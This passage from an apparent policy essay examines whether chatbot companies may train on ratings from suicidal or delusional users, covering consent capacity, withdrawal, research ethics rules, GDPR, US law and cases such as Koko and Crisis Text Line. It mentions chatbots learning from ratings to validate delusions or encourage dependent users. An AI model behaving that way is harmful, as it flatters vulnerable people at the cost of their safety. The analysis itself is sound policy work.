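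Lack of capacity was more common for decisions about treatment. Of 67 inpatients with depression, 31% lacked the capacity to decide about their medication or hospital care (95% confidence interval, 20% to 44%). Because these were inpatients rather than outpatients, the difference may have more to do with how ill people were than with the kind of decision.

Suicidal patients may be at higher risk of impaired capacity to consent. Olié, Catanzaro and colleagues (2023), in *The capacity to consent to treatment is altered in suicidal patients*, interviewed 60 depressed inpatients in France, 33 of whom had attempted suicide at some point in their lives. Overall, 60% of the patients scored below the cut-off for understanding, 53% for reasoning and 30% for appreciation. Those who had attempted suicide scored lower than the others on these three abilities and on expressing a choice. After adjustment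 for insight and the severity of depression, the difference remained for all but understanding.

Those percentages are high partly because of where the cut-offs lie. The median score for understanding was 4.6 and the cut-off was 5, so the typical patient only just fell short. The study also compared people by their history of attempts, not by whether they were suicidal on the day, and its questions were about treatment. It gives a reason to check whether Martin could decide about a transcript, but it hardly settles the question.

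How much capacity a person needs also depends on what is at stake. According to *Research on the pathophysiology, treatment, and prevention of suicide*, a review that argues for including suicidal people in studies, refusing treatment generally takes more capacity than accepting it, and joining a trial that might help may take less than refusing treatment altogether. The review finds no empirical evidence to justify barring suicidal patients as a group from research.

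On this sliding scale, letting a company train on one conversation without a name attached would usually be a fairly low-risk decision, and many people with suicidal thoughts could make it if someone explained it to them. The risk rises when the text identifies people or describes a crime, or when strangers will read it.

### The hour

A person may be less able to make decisions at three in the morning than at noon. *The Mind After Midnight* (Tubbs, Fernandez et al., 2022) proposes that being awake at night, when the body expects to sleep, worsens people's mood and weakens their planning and self-control. In American data adjusted for the number of people awake, the risk of suicide was about three times as high between midnight and 6 a.m. as at other times. Most suicides happen during the day, when most people are awake.

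People also seem to write about suicide more often at these hours. Posts to SuicideWatch, a section of Reddit, peaked between 2 and 5 a.m., while those to a general question forum peaked between 8 and 11 p.m. If chatbot users behave similarly, conversations like Martin's are most common when people are least able to think about data retention.

The evidence about judgment is less direct than the name of the hypothesis suggests. Tubbs and colleagues note that the decision-making studies they rely on tested people during the day after a bad night. These studies therefore did not measure capacity to consent at night.

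Suicidal thoughts can change within hours. In *Digital phenotypes of real-time suicidal ideation*, 54 people who had recently attempted suicide rated their thoughts four times a day for 28 days. About a third of the ratings differed from the previous one by at least a standard deviation, a measure of spread. *Variability and Influencing Factors of Suicidal Ideation in Adolescents*, which followed 51 young psychiatric inpatients for a week, also found that suicidal thoughts fluctuated substantially and varied with the time of day. A label marking an account as suicidal would therefore soon be out of date, and a decision the user made at their worst moment might be too.

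### The case for letting people contribute

A defender of the present arrangement could say that Martin pressed a button he was free to ignore, that his conversation might help the chatbot save someone else, and that excluding it because he was in distress would be paternalistic. Each claim has some merit. The Belmont Report raises the same worry about prisoners. Respect for persons seems to require both letting them volunteer for research and protecting them from pressure to do so, which the report calls a dilemma and does not resolve.

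Suicidal people often want to take part in research. For *An Emergency Department Survey on Research Participation* (Skoblenick, Hsu and Swainson, 2023), a nurse approached 51 patients at a Canadian hospital, most of them within hours of arriving with suicidal thoughts or after an attempt. One declined to hear more. Of the other 50, 84% said they would be interested in joining a hypothetical trial of ketamine, which can reduce suicidal thoughts quickly. Some were probably hoping for the drug, as the researchers acknowledge, and nobody offers Martin a treatment in return for his transcript. But depressed patients in other studies overwhelmingly gave altruistic reasons for enrolling, and *Carers' Motivations for, and Experiences of, Participating in Suicide Research* reports that a wish to help others is the main motive in the wider literature too.

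Taking part doesn't seem to harm most people either. *The benefits and risks of asking research participants about suicide* (Blades, Stritzke and colleagues, 2018), a meta-analysis of 18 studies, found that suicidal thoughts fell slightly after researchers asked about suicide or showed people related material (an effect of 0.13 standard deviations), and that the odds of suicidal behaviour were 29% lower. Because suicidal thoughts come and go, some of the fall may have happened anyway. Cappelli, Polihronis and Cloutier, in *What's the harm in asking?*, pooled eight studies that compared people who were asked with people who weren't, and found no significant effect on suicidal behaviour, self-harm or distress. They want more good trials before drawing a firm conclusion.

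Averages can hide a minority who fare worse. *What do young adolescents think about taking part in longitudinal self-harm research?* reports that most school pupils in one survey enjoyed taking part, but those who had thought about self-harm or done it were more likely to find the questions upsetting. *Adolescents' reactions to participating in ethically sensitive research* cites an earlier study in which 6% of people who had recently suffered physical or sexual abuse regretted participating and 45% found it beneficial.

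This evidence undermines the assumption that people in crisis are too fragile to approach. If asking suicidal people about suicide is safe, asking them about a transcript is probably safe too, so a company can't cite their fragility as a reason not to ask. The evidence is much weaker support for treating a button press as informed consent, because the participants knew they were in a study and could refuse. The button also lacks the safeguards set out in the review that argues for including suicidal patients: consent must be valid, the patient must not be at imminent risk of harm, and researchers should monitor consent and assess capacity.

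The charge of paternalism is also weaker than it sounds, because a company that declined to train on Martin's conversation tonight wouldn't be silencing him. He would lose only the chance to share it for training at 2:40 in the morning, which he probably didn't know he had. He could still rate the answer, and the company could invite him to share the conversation next week.

Rated conversations can benefit other people, and they have already helped Anthropic's researchers find harmful patterns. The Belmont Report allows benefits to society to justify some risk to participants, as long as their rights are protected. It also warns against choosing people for research because they are easy to reach. Crisis conversations are easy to collect because people in crisis talk to chatbots at night, when other help is hard to find.

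### Taking it back

Martin feels better in the spring and wants the conversation deleted. A study participant could normally withdraw at any time, but whether Martin can withdraw his data depends on how widely it has already been shared or used.

OpenAI's opt-out won't help Martin, because it covers only new conversations. If he had used Gemini, deleting his activity wouldn't remove a chat that reviewers had already seen, because it is no longer connected to his account. Anthropic removes the user's ID, which protects his privacy but probably weakens his control in a similar way, since a record without a name is hard to find when its owner asks for it. Replika lets users withdraw consent, but the withdrawal doesn't make earlier processing unlawful.

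Training is even harder to reverse. It adjusts a model's many internal numbers a little at a time, and each adjustment depends on the earlier ones, so Martin's conversation isn't stored in any one place that an engineer could erase. The sure way to remove its influence is to retrain without it, starting from a version that predates it, which no company is likely to do for one person. A reward model trained on the conversation may also have influenced a chatbot, which may then have generated training examples for its successor.

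Martin can't undo his record's influence on the chatbot after training, but that influence is normally tiny. His words could matter more, because a chatbot that learns directly from approved conversations, as in KTO, could in principle repeat details from them. Either way, the time to withdraw is before training starts, and a company could easily give users that chance by holding rated conversations for a while before using them.

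### People who never pressed anything

Martin's transcript also mentions his brother and stepfather, and Dana's describes her neighbours as spies. The Belmont Report counts risks to participants' families among the risks of research, but a rating form has no place for these people to give their agreement, and removing Martin's user ID leaves his brother's name in the text.

Replika's policy forbids users to share other people's personal data, and holds those who do "solely responsible" for making sure that those people receive notice of the policy. Probably few users do this. It would be dangerous for someone describing a violent partner, because giving notice would reveal the conversation to the partner.

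Requiring everyone's consent would be no better. People have always discussed their families with friends and therapists without asking permission, and an abuser shouldn't have a veto over what a victim says. The stepfather and the brother have a narrower interest, in what happens to the account afterwards. A friend who hears it doesn't usually keep a written copy for five years or use it to build a product. The company can protect these people much better than Martin can, by removing names and other identifying details before anyone reads the conversation or trains a model on it. Some risk remains, because an unusual enough family history can identify people without names.

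In its policy on sensitive information, Replika asks users not to mention their health, but acknowledges that conversations with a companion may lead them to. Where the law requires explicit consent, Replika treats users as having given it if they continue to provide such details after seeing the notice. On this reading, a man who writes that he wants to die has thereby agreed to the processing of his health data.

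### Other ways to ask

The easiest improvement would be a clearer notice at the button. In two lines, it could state that rating an answer sends the whole conversation, that staff may read it, and that this applies even if the user has opted out. In a crisis, however, the notice might do harm. A suicidal person who learns in the middle of a conversation that strangers may read it could stop talking, and may be in no condition to take in the notice anyway. Separating rating from sharing would avoid most of these problems. One button would record that the answer helped, and a second, optional button would share the text.

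With opt-in, the company would collect nothing beyond the rating unless the user had agreed beforehand, preferably on an ordinary day. Companies already offer business customers something close to this. At OpenAI, sharing of evaluation and fine-tuning data is off until an organization's account owner turns it on, and at Anthropic the owner of a Team or Enterprise plan can turn off the rating buttons for every member. Opt-in would have respected Martin's earlier decision. It would also shrink the data and skew it towards people comfortable with sharing, and someone who agreed in January with recipes in mind may not have considered a night like this. An exception for conversations about health or suicide would partly address that last problem.

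A company could also collect nothing during a crisis. Replika already uses automated systems to detect messages that suggest a crisis and show safety resources, and the same systems could stop the conversation from being transferred. This would protect people who can't give informed consent, at least when detection works, but it would also exclude people who can consent and would like to help. Suicide researchers object to this kind of blanket exclusion.

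Deferred consent is a compromise from emergency medicine in which researchers enrol and treat a patient who can't consent, and ask for consent afterwards. *The "Petechiae in children" (PiC) study*, which tested rapid diagnosis in feverish children, planned to approach parents, ideally within 24 hours, for consent to use the data already collected and to continue participation. Alcock, Blackwood and colleagues (2026) add in *Deferred consent in emergency neurocritical research* that approaching distressed relatives in the acute phase may itself be harmful.

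The usual justification for deferred consent doesn't carry over to chatbots. According to *Trials using deferred consent in the emergency setting*, a review of people's attitudes, the practice is most acceptable when the research is low-risk, the treatment has to start quickly and the patient may benefit. Training a model on Martin's conversation isn't urgent and won't treat him. But the lack of urgency makes a stricter version possible. *Exploring the inclusion of under-served groups in trials methodology research* points out that in emergency trials, the treatment and data collection have usually happened by the time anyone asks for consent. A chatbot company could store the conversation without using it, ask a week or two later, and delete it unless the person says yes.

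Some evidence suggests people would accept this. In the Canadian survey by Skoblenick and colleagues, 96% were interested in a follow-up call after a week, though from a health provider about a trial. Capacity can also return. In one study that Hindmarch and colleagues include, inpatients with depression were more likely than those with schizophrenia and related disorders to regain it within a month of treatment.

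Many users wouldn't answer a request for consent. Suppose the company asks 1,000 users for permission to use one conversation each, 300 reply, and 84% of those agree, the same share that was interested in the Canadian trial. The company could then use 252 conversations and would have to delete the other 748, including those of everyone who had died. As with any later survey of users, the replies would not reliably show how often the chatbot does harm.

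Asking later also creates privacy problems. The company has to keep the conversation linked to the account until then, which delays the de-identification that protects the user. The request would have to be neutral and stay inside the app, because a partner or parent who reads the user's phone could see a message that mentions suicide. A fixed delay also doesn't guarantee recovery. Dana may be just as sure about the router in two weeks, and gladly agree to share the conversation because she regards it as evidence.

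## What do research rules and data law require?

In the United States, the main rules on human-subjects research rarely apply to a company that collects ratings from its own chatbot's users. European data law is stricter, because a conversation about suicide or delusions can count as health data, and a company will usually need explicit consent to train on it. American privacy law mainly covers broken privacy promises, young children's data and the sharing of data with outsiders. New state chatbot laws focus on how a chatbot responds to a person in crisis and barely address what the company does with the conversation afterwards.

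### When a rating counts as research

US federal agencies share a set of regulations on research with people, known as the Common Rule. HHS's *Unofficial Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018) defines research as a systematic investigation "designed to develop or contribute to generalizable knowledge". A human subject is a living person from whom an investigator gets information through interaction or intervention, or whose identifiable private information the investigator uses. Changing someone's surroundings for research purposes is an intervention. A study that randomly gave some users a more flattering chatbot would therefore probably have human subjects, even if no researcher spoke to them.

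Whether an investigation counts as research depends largely on its purpose. Training on Martin's rating to make a better chatbot is usually product improvement. If the same engineers use the same record to learn how suicidal people in general judge advice, that is much closer to research. The distinction is unclear because a reward model is built to generalise from some people's choices to everyone else's, and it's debatable whether its scores count as "knowledge" under the rule. Publication is good evidence that a study was meant to add to general knowledge, but the definition doesn't require it.

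US research rules seldom apply when a private company collects preference data. The Common Rule covers only research that a federal agency conducts, supports or otherwise regulates. When the agencies revised it, they decided against extending it to clinical trials without federal funding, according to the Federal Register's *Federal Policy for the Protection of Human Subjects* (2017). The Food and Drug Administration has separate rules for trials of drugs and medical devices, regardless of funding, but a company comparing thumbs-up rates on a general chatbot isn't normally running such a trial.

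The table applies these tests to a rated conversation like Martin's.

| Use of the conversation | Research? | Does the Common Rule apply? |
|---|---|---|
| A company trains its next chatbot on it | Usually not | No |
| A company publishes a study of how distressed users rate answers | Yes | Not without federal support or regulation |
| A federally funded university team studies a copy without identifying details | Yes | Usually exempt |
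| The same team studies a copy that identifies Martin | Yes | Yes, normally with ethics review |
| The same team randomly assigns people in crisis to different chatbots | Yes | Yes, with ethics review |

The broad exemption in the third row lets researchers use existing private information without consent if they record it so that nobody can readily identify the people in it, don't contact those people and don't try to re-identify them. Even a mental health study can fall outside the rules altogether if its data are anonymous. In *Single-session interventions embedded within tumblr*, researchers tested short courses from Koko, a peer-support service, on users of the social network Tumblr. After consulting the ethics board at Stony Brook University, they treated the study as research without human subjects because the data were completely anonymous.

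Removing Martin's user ID might not be enough to qualify for this exemption, since what he wrote about his brother and stepfather could still identify him. If it were enough, the exemption would apply whatever his state of mind at 2:40 in the morning, because it depends on whether others can identify him, not on whether he was able to consent.

### Extra protection, and the harm of exclusion

Where the Common Rule applies in full, an institutional review board (IRB) has to approve the research. The board needs at least five members, including one whose main concerns aren't scientific and one with no other tie to the institution. It must check that the choice of subjects is fair, with particular attention to people who are vulnerable to coercion or undue influence. The rule's examples are children, prisoners, people with impaired decision-making capacity, and economically or educationally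 disadvantaged people.

If such people are likely to take part, the study must include additional safeguards. The University of Portland's *Vulnerable Populations* says these groups may need more consideration or protection. Under the rule, the board chooses the safeguards. In Martin's case, it might ask for a capacity assessment, or ask the researchers to seek his consent again once he is well.

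These examples identify vulnerable people by group, an approach Luna criticised. But "impaired decision-making capacity" can describe a temporary state, so it could cover Dana this week and not next month. It may not cover Martin, who could be suicidal and still able to decide about a transcript. A board could still protect him, because the examples aren't a complete list.

The Declaration of Helsinki is the World Medical Association's statement of ethics for medical research. Its 2024 revision recognises that vulnerability can depend on circumstances and change over time, which is close to Luna's idea of layers of vulnerability. It also warns that leaving vulnerable people out of research can perpetuate or worsen their disadvantages, so researchers have to weigh the harms of exclusion against those of inclusion.

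The declaration also requires that research with people in situations of particular vulnerability respond to their health needs, and that they stand to benefit from its findings. Researchers should include them only if the research can't be done with a less vulnerable group, or if leaving them out would make their disadvantages worse. By this standard, there is a good case for studying Martin's conversation to improve how chatbots respond to suicidal people, but hardly any for using it to make a chatbot more popular in general.

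The declaration isn't a law, and ordinary product development isn't medical research. For preference data, it is useful as an argument against the easy policies of taking every rating because the terms allow it and discarding every rating from a person in crisis because that seems safe.

### Facebook's experiment with emotions

For a week in January 2012, researchers altered the emotional content of the News Feeds of 689,003 Facebook users (Chiong, *Informed consent in social media research*, 2014). When they held back some positive posts, users wrote fewer positive posts and more negative ones. Holding back negative posts had the opposite effect, and both effects were very small.

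Facebook didn't tell these users that they were in an experiment. The researchers wrote in their 2014 paper that everyone had agreed to the company's Data Use Policy before opening an account, "constituting informed consent for this research". Social Science Space's *On the Ethics of Facebook and Drawing the Right Conclusions* (2014) questions whether the clauses allowing research were in effect at the time.

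Two of the three researchers had worked on the study at Cornell University, but Cornell's IRB decided that the project fell outside its programme because Facebook had run the experiment for internal purposes. After a public outcry, the journal *PNAS* published an expression of concern, which Retraction Watch reprinted. Editor-in-chief Inder Verma wrote that Facebook, as a private company, had no duty to follow the Common Rule, but that its practices may still have fallen short of the principles of obtaining informed consent and letting participants opt out.

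Some universities close this gap voluntarily by promising to apply the Common Rule to all their research. The Laboratorium's *Three Letters About the Facebook Study* (2014) corrects the blog's earlier assumption that Cornell was one of them, because Cornell's latest agreement covered only federally funded work. A 2002 Maryland law requires anyone who does research on people in the state to follow the federal rules, whoever funds it. Two Maryland law professors, James Grimmelmann and Leslie Meltzer Henry, argued that Facebook had broken this law. A company could still reply that it was improving a product and not doing research.

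Facebook responded by changing its internal procedures. In *Research at Facebook*, Schroepfer (2014), then chief technology officer, announced closer review of studies that concern particular groups, such as people of a certain age, or deeply personal matters, such as emotions. The company set up a panel of senior researchers, engineers, lawyers and privacy staff to conduct the reviews, and added research practices to new engineers' training. Schroepfer conceded that Facebook should have considered ways to study the question without an experiment. He did not promise in the announcement to ask users for consent or to put an outsider on the panel.

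The experiment resembles an A/B test more than a thumbs-up rating, because Facebook changed what people saw and measured what they did next. A chatbot company that tests a more flattering version on randomly chosen users, some of them in crisis, is as free to do so under the Common Rule as Facebook was. The case is less relevant to whether giving a rating amounts to consent, since Facebook's users hadn't rated anything. But it does show how little weight a journal's editors gave to a general policy that people accept when they join.

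### Crisis Text Line and Loris.ai

Crisis Text Line is an American charity whose trained volunteers exchange text messages with people in distress. It gave texters a link to its terms of service when they first made contact, and those terms allowed uses of their messages beyond the conversation. In *Crisis Text Line, from my perspective* (2022), danah boyd, a founding member of the charity's board, writes that she knew no one in crisis would read terms of service.

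The charity removed identifying details from conversations and shared them with Loris.ai, a for-profit company that the charity's founder had started and in which the charity kept a significant stake. According to Trujillo (2025), in *Response From Crisis Text Line to "Commentary on 'Protecting User Privacy'"*, Loris aimed to help other businesses calm tense conversations and reduce stress for their customers and employees.

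Boyd judged each use of the messages by whom it helped. She thought it would be unethical not to use them to train volunteers, because better training helps the next person who writes in. She also supported analysing incoming messages to decide whom to answer first when there were too few volunteers, although she knew the signals could be biased. She found outside research harder to justify, since texters hadn't contacted the service to be studied. She accepted research that could help the service or similar services, with restricted access to cleaned data and contracts that forbade re-identification.

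Boyd voted to create Loris, hoping that if more people learned these skills, fewer would need a crisis line. Other board members saw it partly as a way to fund the charity. Boyd writes that she would not have voted for it if she had known what she knows now.

Politico reported the arrangement in January 2022. The privacy group EPIC objected that commercial use of such messages is unethical, however carefully anyone removes identifying details. Within days the charity ended the sharing and asked Loris to delete the data. In *An Update on Data Privacy, Our Community and Our Service*, Crisis Text Line also announced a short summary at the top of its terms and promised to test better ways of asking for consent. Trujillo, its chief executive, adds that Loris had not accessed any data after early 2020, that the charity made no money from the arrangement, and that an IRB has overseen its in-house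 research since 2023.

Texters can have their data deleted by sending DELETE, but they have to accept the privacy policy before they can get help. About two-thirds of those who answer the charity's survey have no access to professional mental health support, so refusing the policy may leave them with nobody to talk to. A chatbot's rating button is better in this respect because a user can ignore it and keep talking.

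The case suggests that people may still object to what their data is used for, even after their names are removed. It also provides a sensible test for using ratings, which is whether the use helps people in the same position as those who gave them. This test is hard to apply to a general chatbot, because the same model may answer suicidal people, write advertising copy and plan holidays, and Martin's rating could affect all of it. But the dispute was about sharing conversations, and it provides no evidence on whether people in crisis judge answers well.

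### Koko's test of GPT-3

Koko connects people who want emotional support with other users, who reply anonymously. In October 2022, it let the people writing replies use drafts from GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, which they could edit, send or reject. Gizmodo's *A Mental Health App Tested ChatGPT on Its Users* reports that the test involved about 4,000 users and 30,000 messages.

Accounts differ on how much those users knew. In January 2023, Koko's co-founder Rob Morris wrote on Twitter that the approach failed "once people learned" that a machine had helped to write the messages. Many readers concluded that Koko had deceived people in distress. Morris told Gizmodo that "people" meant him and his team. He said users had known all along because Koko described the feature when they joined and labelled each machine-assisted message "written in collaboration with Koko Bot".

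However, in *Controversy erupts over non-consensual AI mental health experiment*, Edwards quotes the introduction to Koko's server on the chat platform Discord, which offered to connect users with "real people who truly get you". A user could have seen both this promise and the label, and it's hard to know which they would have believed.

Koko had no IRB approval for the test. Morris argued at first that it would be exempt from consent requirements because he didn't plan to publish the results. The definition of research doesn't depend on plans to publish, but he hardly needed the argument. Edwards's article originally stated that such research was illegal without informed consent, and was later corrected to say that the law applies only to federal research projects. After the criticism, Morris announced that Koko's clinical advisory board would discuss guidelines for future work, including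 IRB approval.

Of the three cases, Koko's is the most relevant to the problem with ratings. Users rated AI-assisted messages significantly higher than messages people wrote alone, yet Koko withdrew the feature after a few days because the messages felt "sterile" to its own team. A company that relied only on ratings would have kept it. Neither the ratings nor the team's reaction shows which messages helped more, since Koko reported no measure of how the recipients fared. Response times also fell by half, so users may have rated the messages higher because they arrived faster. Koko reported comparing the ratings but did not mention training a model on them.

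### Health data in Europe

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to any company that offers its services to people in the EU, wherever the company is based. It covers commercial use as well as research, so the distinction that keeps American companies outside the Common Rule matters much less. Every use of personal data needs one of the legal bases listed in Article 6. Article 9 also prohibits the use of sensitive data, including data about physical or mental health, unless one of its exceptions applies.

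If Martin lives in France, his message that he has decided to kill himself is almost certainly health data. Dana's messages are a less clear case, because she writes about a router and never mentions an illness. But the EU's Court of Justice has read the law broadly. In 2022 it held that publishing the name of someone's partner could reveal their sexual orientation, and so was a use of sensitive data. In 2024 it held that orders for pharmacy-only medicines are health data even if the buyer needs no prescription and might be buying for someone else. By the same reasoning, a conversation may well count as health data if a reader could infer from it, with fair probability, that the user has psychosis.

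A company also creates health data when its software labels Dana's conversation "possible psychosis", even if it uses the label only to keep her rating out of training. A protective filter therefore needs an exception under Article 9 as well.

Explicit consent is the exception that fits training best. Consent under the GDPR must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous. The company must be able to prove it has consent, keep the request separate from other matters, and make withdrawing consent as easy as giving it. "Explicit" means the person expressly states their agreement, for example by ticking an empty box beside a sentence about health data and training.

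A thumbs up is a clear action, but it expresses an opinion of an answer. Without a plain request for consent beside it, it's hard to see how it could be explicit consent to anything else. Replika's treatment of continued conversation as consent looks even weaker. The GDPR sets a minimum age for consenting to online services alone, between 13 and 16 depending on the country, but it has no test of an adult's decision-making capacity. Whether Martin could consent at that hour would depend on the general requirements for consent and on national law.

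Other exceptions don't help much. A company may use health data to protect someone's life when that person can't consent, which could justify an emergency response but not training a model on the data a month later. The exception for scientific research requires a basis in EU or national law with suitable safeguards, and a company can't qualify just by calling its product improvement research.

### The limits of legitimate interests

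Companies that train on ordinary personal data often rely on "legitimate interests", one of the legal bases in Article 6. The company must have a real and lawful interest, such as improving its chatbot, and show that it can't reasonably achieve this with less personal data. It must then weigh that interest against the user's rights and reasonable expectations. Users also have a right to object.

In December 2024, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national privacy regulators, accepted that legitimate interests can in principle be a legal basis for training AI models. Its opinion didn't deal with sensitive data. In May 2025, a higher court in Cologne refused to stop Meta from training on public posts by adult users. The most important differences in Martin's case are that his conversation was private and he had opted out of training. He could fairly argue that he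 didn't expect a thumbs up to cancel his opt-out.

More importantly, Article 9 has no exception for legitimate interests. A company could pass the balancing test for legitimate interests and still have no right to use the part of a conversation about suicide. It may also be unable to use the rest of the conversation. In a 2023 case about Meta, the Court of Justice held that if a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together and can't separate them, the prohibition covers the whole set.

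The EU may loosen these rules. On 21 October 2026, member states agreed a negotiating position on the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) presents as a simplification. According to KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026), a new article would expressly allow companies to develop and run AI systems on the basis of legitimate interests, without consent. Companies often rely on this basis already, but whether they can legally do so is disputed. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reports that the governments want to keep the GDPR's current definition of personal data.

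This is still a proposal. The European Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027, and negotiations between the institutions will follow. The Austrian privacy group noyb, in *AI* (2026), condemns the plan as "digital expropriation" of Europeans and warns of massive loopholes. Article 9 is more important for crisis conversations, because a new basis for AI training under Article 6 would not by itself lift the prohibition on using health data. The European Commission's original proposal of November 2025 did include a further exception for sensitive data that remain in a training set despite efforts to keep them out.

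Regulators can already enforce data law against chatbot companies. In 2025, Italy's data protection authority fined Luka, which makes Replika, €5 million, partly because the company had not identified a valid legal basis for using people's data. The authority opened a separate investigation into how Luka trained its model.

The EU's AI Act may also apply to what a model learns from ratings. Since February 2025 it has banned AI systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or social and economic situation, if this seriously distorts people's behaviour and is likely to cause significant harm. The ban covers effects as well as intentions, so a chatbot that had learned to encourage only its most dependent users, as in the simulations by Williams and colleagues, might break the law even if nobody had planned it. But the ban covers only the listed vulnerabilities, and dependence on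 a chatbot isn't obviously one of them.

### Why American health privacy law seldom applies

The main federal health privacy law in the US, HIPAA, protects health information only when certain parties hold it, though many Americans assume that anything they reveal about their health is legally protected. It covers health insurers, most doctors and hospitals, firms that process their claims, and contractors who handle patient data for any of them. HIPAA will probably protect Martin's message if he types it into a hospital's chatbot, but probably not if he types it into an ordinary consumer chatbot, because the company that runs it isn't treating him or working for anyone who is.

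The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) fills part of this gap through its power to act against unfair or deceptive practices. In 2023, the online therapy company BetterHelp agreed to pay $7.8 million to settle charges that it had promised to keep health information private and then shared data with Facebook, Snapchat and others for advertising. The data included email addresses and the fact that people had sought therapy. In 2024, the telehealth company Cerebral agreed to pay more than $7 million in a case that also involved sharing sensitive data with advertisers.

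Both cases concerned disclosure to outside companies. A chatbot company that keeps ratings to itself and describes their use in its policies is in a stronger position, though less so with users who have opted out. In 2024, FTC staff warned that a company might act deceptively if it quietly rewrote its terms to allow AI training. One could make a similar argument about a rating button that overrides a prominent opt-out setting, especially if the company explains this only on a help page, but this would be a new kind of case.

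The FTC can also make a company delete its models, a remedy that an individual user is unlikely to get. In 2021, it required the photo app Everalbum to delete both users' pictures and the models it had built from them. A similar order against a chatbot company could cover a reward model trained on improperly obtained ratings. It would be harder to decide what to do about later chatbots trained with that reward model.

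In September 2025, the FTC ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI, to explain how they run chatbots that act as companions. It asked how they use personal information from conversations and how they make money from users' engagement. Such an inquiry can lead to enforcement, but it creates no new duties for companies in general.

Children under 13 have stronger protection. The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) requires a service to get a parent's consent before collecting a child's personal information if the service is aimed at children or knows the user is a child. The FTC amended the rules in 2025, and most companies had until April 2026 to comply. In its explanation of the changes, the agency said that passing a child's information to third parties to train AI isn't an integral part of a service, so a company needs separate consent from a parent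 to do it.

COPPA, the US children's online privacy law, also bars companies from keeping children's data indefinitely. In 2023 Amazon agreed to pay $25 million to settle charges that it had kept children's Alexa voice recordings and failed to honour parents' deletion requests. Amazon had said it kept the recordings partly to improve its speech recognition. COPPA covers only children under 13, so these protections would not apply to a suicidal 15-year-old.

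### State laws on chatbots

Several states have passed laws on chatbots for mental health or companionship. The table lists the main ones as enacted, along with a broader Washington law on health data.

| Law | In force since | Main subject | Training on messages or ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington, My Health My Data Act | March 2024 | Health data outside HIPAA | Consent for collection beyond what the requested service needs |
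| Utah, HB 452 | May 2025 | Mental-health chatbots | Limits on selling or sharing messages, no ban on the company's own training |
| Illinois, HB 1806 | August 2025 | AI in therapy | No clause on ratings |
| New York, AI companion law | November 2025 | Companion chatbots | No clause |
| California, SB 243 | January 2026 | Companion chatbots | No clause |

The New York and California laws require companies to make clear that the user is talking to a machine and to have a procedure for responding when a user expresses suicidal thoughts, such as referring them to a crisis service. California adds protections for minors and, from July 2027, requires annual reports to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention. A company could meet all these requirements in Martin's conversation and train on his rating the next day without breaking either law.

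Utah's law is more relevant. A company that offers a mental-health chatbot may not sell a user's messages or share them with third parties, with some exceptions, such as sharing them with a contractor the chatbot needs to work. The company can still train its own model on them. The law covers only chatbots that offer something like therapy, or that a reasonable person would believe can provide it, so a general assistant may not be covered.

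Illinois bars companies from offering therapy through AI unless a licensed professional provides it. A therapist who wants to use AI on a recorded or transcribed session needs the client's written consent, and accepting general terms of use doesn't count. This consent requirement is much stricter than any rule that applies to a rating button. But it protects therapists' clients, and it's unclear whether it also protects someone who tells a general chatbot the same things.

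Washington's health data law has no special rules for chatbots, but it may be the most useful of the five to someone like Dana. It covers health information that a company infers from other data, including by machine learning. The company needs consent for a specified purpose to do more with this information than the requested service requires, and acceptance of broad terms of use doesn't count as consent. Training the next model is arguably unnecessary for answering Dana's question. A company might reply that it removes identifying details first, since the law doesn't cover properly de-identified data. The outcome could then depend on whether her story can still be linked to her.

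California's AB 1064 would have kept companion chatbots away from children if the chatbots could foreseeably put validating a user's beliefs ahead of accuracy or the child's safety, which is behaviour that such ratings can teach. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in October 2025, saying its restrictions were so broad that they might amount to a ban on minors using these products.

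## Should ratings from people in crisis be removed?

Developers have good reason not to use ratings from people in severe crisis as a reward. These ratings may train a chatbot to do the opposite of what would help, and removing them discards little ordinary data. But removal is only a partial remedy, because software misses some cases, probably the subtler ones, and a reward model trained without these ratings will still score answers to people in crisis based on what other users liked.

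### Four ways to remove a rating

"Removing the ratings" could mean at least four policies. The table shows how each would apply to Dana, who approved an answer that confirmed her delusion, and to Martin, who approved one that led him to ring his sister.

| Policy | Dana's thumbs up | Martin's thumbs up | Main loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop every rating from a flagged user | Removed | Removed | The user's ratings of everything else |
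| Drop flagged conversations | Removed | Removed | Accurate ratings of good crisis answers |
| Drop only approval of harmful answers | Removed | Kept | Any approval that the judge of harm gets wrong |
| Keep the data for safety tests, not as reward | Kept for tests | Kept for tests | The user's direct influence on training |

Removing every rating from a flagged user would discard even their rating of a pasta recipe, along with any ratings they give next month unless the flag expires. This policy also requires a lasting link between people and their ratings. Anthropic separates feedback from user IDs, so it would probably have to weaken that protection to apply the policy.

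Dropping flagged conversations avoids both problems, but it discards Martin's accurate rating along with Dana's. This is a loss because a developer would want the model to give more good answers to suicidal people.

If a company removes only the ratings that approve of harmful answers, it can keep Martin's, but someone has to decide which answers were harmful. Clinicians who judged ChatGPT's answers in mental health conversations for OpenAI agreed with each other only 71 to 77% of the time. AI judges aren't an easy substitute, since using them to veto harmful examples only partly worked in simulations by Williams and colleagues.

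*Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) audited users' conversations with Ash, a mental health chatbot. One user had wanted to cut themselves that morning and wrote that after talking to Ash "the urge went away". The audit counted the conversation as a safety failure because Ash had offered no crisis resources, although it had done so a week earlier and did so again three days later. A filter built on the same rule would delete this user's praise, and it isn't clear that it should.

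Under the testing policy, a developer gives each new model Dana's messages and has clinicians or another model judge the reply. Her thumbs up doesn't affect the score, though it can help researchers find answers that please people but harm them. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports results from a similar test on conversations with signs of delusions, psychosis or mania. The share of acceptable answers rose from 27% to 93% between two versions of ChatGPT's default model. OpenAI doesn't say in the addendum whether the test conversations came from users.

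Testing reduces privacy because the conversation stays on file and people may read it. The policy also fails if the company later compares model versions by their thumbs-up rates, since Dana's approval would still influence which one it chooses.

### What a detector would catch

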